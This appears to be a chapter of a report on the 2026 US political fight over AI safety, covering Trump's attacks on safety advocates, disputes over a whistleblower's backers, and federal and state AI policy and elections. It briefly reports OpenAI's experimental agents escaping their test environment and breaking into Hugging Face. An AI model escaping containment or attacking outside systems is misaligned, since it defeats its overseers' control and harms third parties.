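On September 13, the day after the essay, Trump spoke vaguely of "negative forces". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes a barrage of posts the next day on Truth Social, Trump's social network, in which the president called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

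Trump grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He also argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their companies.

That question is hard to reconcile with the theory of regulatory capture, because Anthropic and OpenAI can't be supporting the rules for profit if the rules would cripple them. A critic could reply that executives might misjudge their own interests, or that a rule might hurt every company while hurting small ones most, but Trump made neither argument.

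Later that day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a call from the president on speakerphone while on stage at the "All-In" podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience of thousands of executives, investors and founders that an AI takeover was a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over". The podcast had made a similar argument the previous week, when David Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the large companies.

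Basu sees Trump as attaching his own grievances to a story that his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. The timing supports this, because Sacks and his co-hosts spoke first. But Trump had already used the word "hoax" himself, for the Epstein files and for complaints about the cost of living.

The "psyop" theory depends heavily on timing. Coxon resigned exactly eight weeks before the November 3 midterm elections and seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. His thread cites that attack as a warning and doesn't mention the election. The timing alone can't show which event influenced him, if either did.

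### "Americanism, not Effective Altruism"

Government accounts joined in that week. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that the administration was casting effective altruists as "the enemy". The article included a picture from @DoWCTO, an account named for the chief technology officer of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

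A Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and the White House reposted it. The slogan replaces "globalism" in Trump's 2016 convention line, "Americanism, not globalism", which implies that effective altruists are the new globalists. It was the closest any government publication came that month to directly calling AI safety advocates globalists.

The slogan is hard to argue with because it makes no definite claim. It could mean that effective altruists value foreigners' lives as much as Americans', which most of them would admit, or that they are disloyal, a much more serious charge that would need evidence about particular people. A podcast host can blur this distinction with few consequences, but members of a domestic movement have more reason to worry about the meaning when a military department attacks the movement in its own name.

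### The speech at the United Nations

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on September 22. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) describes a 37-minute speech on Iran, Ukraine and several other subjects. Roll Call, a Washington newspaper that keeps transcripts of his speeches, counted 5,230 words. About 460 of them, near the end, concerned AI.

Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) has the fullest transcription of that passage, in which Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence. The transcript in Griffing's *'Craven Hypocrites!' Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (2026) has "global scheme" instead. This is probably a transcription error, since Griffing's own headline uses "globalist", as do the Associated Press and AFP.

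Trump's remarks in the minutes before this sentence make its target clearer. He accused the UN of imposing the agenda of unelected bureaucrats and of trying to establish a global carbon tax on shipping, and he called on countries to leave the International Criminal Court. "There is no global government," he said. He then turned to migration and finally to AI, saying the United States "also" rejected control of it.

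| Trump's words | Whom or what he was describing |
|---|---|
| "globalist bureaucrats" | UN officials |
| "these globalists" | People at the UN who, he said, promote mass migration |
| "globalist scheme" | International control of AI |
| "same group of people" | Those who say that AI will kill everyone |

Trump aimed the word "globalist" at the UN and at plans for international control, not at AI safety advocates. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) also connects the term to calls for international supervision, and treats his attack on safety advocates as a separate comparison with climate warnings.

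However, Trump made the two groups sound alike. He said that the people warning about AI had also come up with "Climate change, open borders". A few minutes earlier he had blamed UN globalists for a carbon tax and mass migration. Trump did not call safety advocates globalists, but a listener could easily conclude that they are, especially after the Pentagon's slogan.

#### What Trump was rejecting

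The president had an actual proposal to oppose. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and for more safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). Guterres was drawing on a new report in which the UN scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

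Employees of AI companies had also used the word "pacing" in their July statement, and Amodei had put it in the title of his essay. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, were due to speak to the Security Council the next day. Roytburg notes that Amodei and Altman were going there to ask for the kind of oversight Trump had just rejected. Critics who say safety advocates want international rules can cite all of this, and would be right about these people.

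"Scheme" is the weak part of Trump's description, because Guterres made his proposal in a televised speech and the executives made theirs at a scheduled public meeting. The United States can also veto any binding Security Council resolution, so the council could not have taken control of American AI without Trump's consent.

Other leaders wanted different things from international cooperation. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, said countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down", and he chose cooperation. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted one set of global principles and standards, partly to make it easier to benefit from AI. A company that sells software in 50 countries might welcome common standards for reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

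#### Trump's case against the people who warn

Trump's main argument was that the people giving the warnings were "the very same people" who had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years because of global warming. Borenstein traces this to a 2018 UN report, which estimated that the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming but did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but it warmed by about 0.45 degrees Celsius in the 12 years before the speech.

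Even an accurate account of climate forecasts would be weak evidence about AI, because the people who make climate forecasts and AI forecasts are mostly different. Trump added that the same group had invented the "Russia Russia Russia hoax". Musk, who spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, had endorsed Amodei's call ten days earlier.

The speech was less dismissive of AI's dangers than the posts of September 14. "We have to be careful," Trump said, and he promised that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". A few sentences later he said that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Both statements could be true if he meant that prosecutors would punish crimes but nobody would restrict development beforehand. Punishment after the fact would be impossible in the disaster Coxon was worried about, because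 it would leave no one to prosecute.

Trump also announced that US government documents would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Safety advocates already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than today's, which some of them want to ban. If officials use the word for ordinary chatbots, they will need another term for the more capable AI that Coxon said the companies were racing toward.

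Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Guterres made the subject sound like science fiction, while Trump treated it as no problem at all. He thought the useful debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control.

### The charge that Coxon had help

By the time of the speech, many critics of AI safety had decided that Coxon's resignation was not what it seemed. Sacks had called it "orchestrated" and described it as part of what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network that he says includes former Biden officials.

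Ben Goertzel supplied more specific evidence on September 15. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has worked toward human-level AI for decades and favors building it openly, so he has long disagreed with people who want to slow down. He took the story at face value until his son looked into Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, lists several connections:

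- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.
- The career-advice group 80,000 Hours, which Moskovitz and Tuna's money also supports, has told people for years to join AI companies and change them from within.
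- After resigning, Coxon told *Time* that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project.

The scholarship figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. Goertzel admits that the exact amount is "online gossip" for now, because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

From this he concludes that Coxon was a committed believer who joined the companies to change them, then chose his moment to leave. The first part is plausible, because Coxon took a scholarship for people concerned with the long-term future and was probably worried about AI before he began training models professionally. The claim that he chose his moment depends mostly on the timing, and Goertzel himself says only that the timing was probably not a coincidence.

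Goertzel is mainly disputing the version that spread in the press, in which a programmer suddenly became frightened of what he was building. Coxon never wrote in the thread that his work had changed his mind. But he introduced himself only as a researcher with three years' experience at two companies, and readers deciding how much to trust him would have wanted to know about the fellowship and the scholarship.

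#### The Stanford Review's case

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review on October 29, begins with OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environment. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Company employees released their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28.

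The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode gave the statement organizational support. Wang traces both groups' links to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's main forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main vehicle for grants.

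Hedley has been involved in the movement for more than a decade, and it is fair to describe him as part of it, but some of the other links are weak. He worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed. Wang criticizes Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, for having worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that organization exists to promote technological and economic progress. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. Such rankings usually combine gifts from a company's employees with those from its political committee, so they do not necessarily reflect a decision by the company.

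Wang writes that the network was able to "instrumentalize" the July breach, the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation. For the resignation, this could mean either that activists who already wanted a slowdown used it once it happened, as they certainly would have, or that they arranged it beforehand. A list of mutual acquaintances can't show which. Advocates also made use of the escape of OpenAI's agents, which nobody suggests effective altruists arranged.

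#### The denial and the PR firm

Coxon denied that he had outside help. On September 25, Smith (2026) wrote in RedState that new reporting had revealed a public relations firm was involved (*AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*).

This is the most damaging evidence against Coxon because it concerns what he said about the publicity itself, rather than whom he knew in 2021. How damaging it is depends on when the firm became involved. If the firm helped plan the thread, his denial was false. If it became involved when hundreds of journalists were trying to reach him, the denial may have been true when he made it and misleading later.

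Financial gain is an unlikely motive. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). That doesn't answer Goertzel, who accuses him of ideology rather than greed.

| What may have happened | Evidence for it | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon feared AI before he joined the companies | Good: the fellowship, plus the reported scholarship | He was not a neutral insider who changed his mind |
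| Publicists helped to spread his message | Smith's report of a PR firm | The publicity was less spontaneous than it looked, and his denial was incomplete or false |
| Activists planned the resignation with him | Timing and shared associates | He chose the date for effect, though his account of Anthropic could still be accurate |
| Somebody paid him to say things he did not believe | Little: he gave up his options, and Goertzel thinks his fears are "heartfelt" | His testimony would be worthless |

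#### What help would say about the warning

Whistleblowers often get professional help. Frances Haugen, who copied thousands of internal documents before leaving Facebook in 2021, had lawyers from a nonprofit and a team of publicists. Facebook disputed her interpretation of the documents, but they were real. Coxon's thread contained no documents, so his readers had to rely more on his word than Haugen's readers did on hers.

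Even so, readers need to trust him for only part of the thread. His prediction about superhuman systems is true or false regardless of who helped him publish it, and people can test it against models' abilities and events like the Hugging Face attack. The same goes for his opinion that American companies could agree to pace their work.

Readers can't check Coxon's report of what colleagues say in private, so a false denial about publicists would be a good reason to trust it less. Hubinger's public reply helps here, because if Anthropic's head of alignment science says Coxon is right, readers no longer need to take Coxon's word that senior people there are afraid. A critic could answer that Hubinger belongs to the same intellectual circle. That is a reason not to count the two men as fully independent judges of the risk, but Hubinger is still a first-hand source about his own opinion.

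### Johnston's count of the backlash

On September 25, Tyler Johnston published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic (Johnston, 2026). He asked whether the attacks on safety advocates were honest skepticism about a well-funded movement or a campaign by the AI industry and its political allies.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how many times a day each appeared. The nine included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing the model-testing nonprofit METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

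All nine had been around for some time, and all rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay, which called for independent evaluators, probably explains the sudden interest in METR.

He found that overlapping groups of accounts produced and amplified much of the material:

| Accounts | Connection to government or industry |
|---|---|
| The White House | Government |
| "All-In" | Ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action |
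| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI companies and funds some of the political groups |
| Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action | Political groups affiliated with the industry |
| Alliance for the Future | Opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors |
| Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger" | None known |
| Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left | None known; he dismisses the fears as industry hype |

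Johnston concludes that the charge of running a coordinated influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism.

The analysis is good evidence that people with money or power at stake were prominent in the backlash, but it can't show how much of the backlash came from them. Johnston chose the accounts because they had pushed the message, so he couldn't learn from them what the typical critic of AI safety was like. That would require a random sample of all critical posts, including those from people with 50 followers. Keyword searches also miss attacks that use unexpected words, and automated tools can mistake a joke or a quotation for an attack. X is also only one platform, popular with investors and journalists, so posts there are weak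 evidence of what people said in Facebook groups, on talk radio or at church.

Johnston also has a stake. He runs the Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and he favors regulating AI. As with Coxon, this is a reason to check his method carefully but not to dismiss his counts.

#### Why a spike does not prove a plan

A sudden rise in similar posts is easy to explain without coordination. One thread was viewed more than 170 million times, which gave people with opinions about AI safety a reason to post at the same time. Critics of the movement had been making their arguments for three years, so they didn't need instructions to repeat them. They also read one another's posts, so once a popular account had posted about Coxon's scholarship, dozens of others could copy the point within an hour without exchanging private messages.

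Shared interests produce the same pattern. Investors in AI start-ups lose money if Congress passes strict rules, so many of them will oppose such rules on the same day, much as farmers in different counties all complain when the price of wheat falls.

This also applies to the other side. Coxon's thread, Hubinger's reply and Amodei's essay appeared within five days, and anyone who tracked posts in favor of AI safety would have found a spike too. Sacks and Wang treat such timing as a sign of orchestration. Johnston relies on similar timing among their allies, as well as ties between the accounts. Anyone who accepts one inference should accept the other, unless one has better evidence.

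Better evidence of coordination would be contracts with publicists, payments to people who post, drafts circulated in advance, or identical phrases in different people's posts with no earlier public source. The report that a PR firm was behind Coxon is evidence of this kind, though its weight depends on when the firm began work. On the other side, the White House openly reposted the Pentagon's slogan, so two parts of the government were visibly spreading the same message. The repost does not show whether the investors who posted similar things that week had spoken to either of them.

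## Effects on American law and policy

Several critics of the AI safety movement took federal posts in 2025, which gave their claims a good chance of becoming policy. The influence of these claims is hard to isolate because officials often choose an argument after they have made up their minds. There is a good case that the framing changed a decision only when officials used one of its four claims, that claim was already circulating, and lobbying, party politics or economic interest would not have led to the same decision.

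| Decision | Claims that officials used | Result for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | None of the four | Win |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Rules hold back American innovation | Win |
| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Foreign rules threaten American companies | Partial win, since testing continued |
| Senate vote on blocking state AI laws, July 2025 | China (on the losing side) | Loss |
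| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | China, and the burden on start-ups | Partial win, since the laws stayed in force |
| Order on testing new models, June 2026 | China | Mixed: testing, but voluntary and shorter |
| Restriction of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | None; officials cited national security | A tougher measure than any state law, lifted after 18 days |

### The veto of SB 1047

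Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a system for high-risk decisions.

Newsom did not question the motives of the bill's supporters, and he agreed with them that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill applied only to large developers, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that it would affect small ones.

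The campaign may still have influenced Governor Newsom. Two weeks before the veto, he told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, a concern that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the investors had both raised. But he also had other reasons to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats opposed it, and he wrote in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who wanted to keep those companies would have hesitated to sign the bill even if nobody had promoted a theory about effective altruists.

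Newsom then asked Li, the best-known scientific opponent of SB 1047, and two other scholars to advise him on guardrails for AI. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that developers disclose more about their models, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. After the repeal, leading developers no longer had to give the government their safety test results.

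The investors wanted Biden's executive order on AI repealed, but Trump had promised to do so before they endorsed him. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel the order on his first day, and he talked about censorship rather than China or donors. The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. When Trump revoked the order, he also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day. A new Republican president would probably have repealed it even if Marc Andreessen had never written about AI. The investors had more influence over its replacement, the AI Action Plan that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan produced.

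Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a concern similar to the fear of global governance.

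Sacks had cited the institute as part of a global governance agenda on the "All-In" podcast three days earlier. The department had almost certainly planned the change before then, and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that February. Britain's Labour government, which was not hostile to effective altruists, had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name the same month. The American center kept testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and its staff ran the jailbreaking test on which a DeepSeek model did very badly.

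The center's problems grew in 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next director resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends.

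After Trump decided that AI should be called "super intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

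Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Kratsios has dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation, which gives them some grounds for concern. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. A White House official blamed coordination problems for the move, which is believable because the center has no permanent head. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but the public would have trouble detecting a change while the center publishes nothing.

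### The fight over state laws

The critics' largest project in Congress was preemption, a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate and tied the ban to federal broadband money. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. When the provision was about to fail, he blamed "outside interests." His list of opponents included China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but not effective altruists.

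The opposition was much broader than the AI safety movement. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations and to keep state laws on children's safety. She briefly accepted a five-year version, then proposed removing the whole provision.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 with Blackburn to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with Blackburn once he knew he had lost. But Republicans controlled the Senate, and many of the objectors were conservatives concerned about children, artists or states' rights, whose objections could not have been answered by calling AI safety advocates donor-funded alarmists.

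In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to try again, warning that China would easily catch up if 50 states wrote their own rules. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but could not get enough votes. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead.

The executive order, which could not itself repeal state laws, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and put some states' broadband money at risk. It also called for Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as children's safety.

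The order's text used two of the four claims: that the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups. The only state law it criticized by name was Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. A draft that leaked in November had also attacked SB 53 and called its focus on catastrophic risk speculative, but Trump signed a version without that passage.

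Sacks and his allies shaped this decision more clearly than the veto or the repeal. They had been making both arguments for years, and the order assigned them to write the next bill. Even so, companies that sell the same product in every state have asked Washington for a single national rule for decades, on matters from food labeling to car emissions. OpenAI, Google and Meta had commercial reasons to want preemption, unrelated to donors or globalists, and the framing gave the administration a patriotic reason to grant it.

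### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The contents of the bills explain the different outcomes better than the framing does. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the outside audits, and it followed the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. Investors and officials argued against AI safety much more loudly in the year between the two decisions, so if the framing had decided the first bill, SB 53 should have been harder to enact.

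Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, just over a week after Trump threatened to sue states over such laws. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law is the strictest of the three because it requires independent audits, so the threat did not make legislators more timid over time.

All three governors are Democrats. Defying Trump rarely hurts a Democratic governor, so party loyalty may have helped these laws after he came out against them. Industry lobbying had a more visible effect, helping to shrink the fines in California and New York, but it did not stop the bills. The framing may also have discouraged legislators in Republican states from introducing bills, though this is almost impossible to measure.

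### The "FDA for AI"

By May 2026 the administration was considering tests of powerful models before release. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) connects this change to growing attention to what frontier models could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos in particular worried officials who had no interest in effective altruism.

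Opponents called the idea an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before they are sold. On May 21 Trump declined to sign an order and canceled an Oval Office event with technology executives, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. He worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

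The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains how the process works:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. Developers may ask the government whether their model meets it.
4. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

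Each developer can refuse to take part. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that Sacks, by then an outside adviser, welcomed the order on X and wrote that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system. That overstates the clause, which, as Taft quotes it, says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing. The clause stops officials from using the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress or a later president could still create a licensing system.

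This is the best evidence that the framing changed a federal decision. Trump gave the China argument as his reason for stopping the first version, and 12 days later he signed one with a review period two-thirds shorter. AI companies would also have preferred a shorter review, so their lobbying may have contributed. The framing did not prevent the policy, however. The administration had promised to clear away barriers to AI, but it now had a process for testing frontier models because it was afraid of what they could do.

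### The restriction on Fable and Mythos

On Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive from his administration. It had released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public that week. Newsday (2026) called the directive the most significant step the United States had taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

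The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A French engineer working in Texas would have lost access along with everyone in France. The order did not ban Fable outright, though some podcasts called it a ban. Anthropic shut off both Mythos and Fable for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

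For 18 days, an administration that opposed licensing used export controls to keep a leading American model off the market. SB 53 does not give California the power to do that. Presidents of both parties have long applied export controls to weapons and advanced chips, so the administration did not need a new agency or a new law.

Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes the directive as a major escalation in the company's "growing showdown" with the administration. Sacks had spent months calling Anthropic the center of a network that wanted to control AI. But the company had also fought the Defense Department that year over limits on military use of its models, and officials had a genuine security worry, since Mythos could help foreign hackers. The government also lifted the restriction within three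 weeks, which would be odd if the aim had been to punish Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### The bills in Congress

Federal legislators changed their approach to preemption in 2026. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

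The draft House bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft also calls for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups joined them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

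Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal safety rules offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | None |
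| Cruz and Blackburn's abandoned compromise, June 2025 | Blocked for five years | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development blocked for three years | Risk disclosure and audits twice a year |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

In a little over a year, supporters of preemption went from offering nothing in return for it to offering a federal power that looks a good deal like the licensing Sacks opposes. The simplest explanation is that they needed Democratic votes and could not get them without a concession. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 must also have made a bill without safety rules harder to defend. Congress had passed neither draft by the November elections.

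### The super PACs

Both camps tried to change who sits in Congress through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. A rival network, Public First, followed within months.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
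| Public First | Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers; Anthropic gave $40 million to its sister nonprofit | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and two unions of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Most of these details come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political groups in the dispute. It does not list Innovation Council Action, which joined the attacks on AI safety advocates in September, among the main spenders. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that nobody could spend its gift on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money.

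Trackers report different spending totals. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites one that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage cites another that counted $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from investors and their allies and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards. The groups favoring safeguards spent about 60 percent more, which undercuts the view that industry money drowned them out. Much of their money also came from people at AI companies.

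Sacks accuses AI safety donors of hiding their spending, but some of the investors' own spending was also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

#### The race against Alex Bores

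The biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. When the network's leaders announced the campaign against him, they said that state laws like his would help Beijing win the AI race.

Their advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps federal agents find immigrants to deport. That was a sensible way to reach Democrats in Manhattan, who were unlikely to abandon a candidate for displeasing Sacks, but it was a strange message from this group, because one of its early donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. In other primaries the network's advertisements often did not mention AI at all. The people who paid for them evidently did not expect the framing to win votes.

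The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

#### The midterms

After that, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

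The network's largest general election expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future beat Public First directly in one race, in Florida, where it backed the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz against Scott Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported. Public First also supported Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was giving up.

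Guardrails Alliance and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, say that all 11 of their targets lost. They count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so the number is 10. Nearly all were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's losses and Public First's wins, most of which followed party lines.

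The new Congress will change the bargaining over preemption. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control, so a bill that overrides state laws will need their support from January. Some Republicans also want a new approach. Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first White House press secretary, concluded in the Washington Examiner article *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety. He urged Republicans to write what he calls Trump's AI accord into law.

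### The administration's position in late 2026

Trump rejects international control of AI and mandatory licensing. Three days after Trump's UN speech, Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi Jinping did not share Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". In practice, the Trump administration has intervened. It runs voluntary tests, has shown that it will use export controls against an American model, and in September asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

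In November the White House said that Trump had formally set up his Super Intelligence Force and would keep the United States ahead in the technology. It also said he had asked his council of science advisers to report on the risks. The statement, as ABC News reported it, did not mention globalists or doomers. Sacks, Kratsios and Andreessen sit on the council, so some of the best-known critics of AI safety will have to state officially what they think the dangers are.

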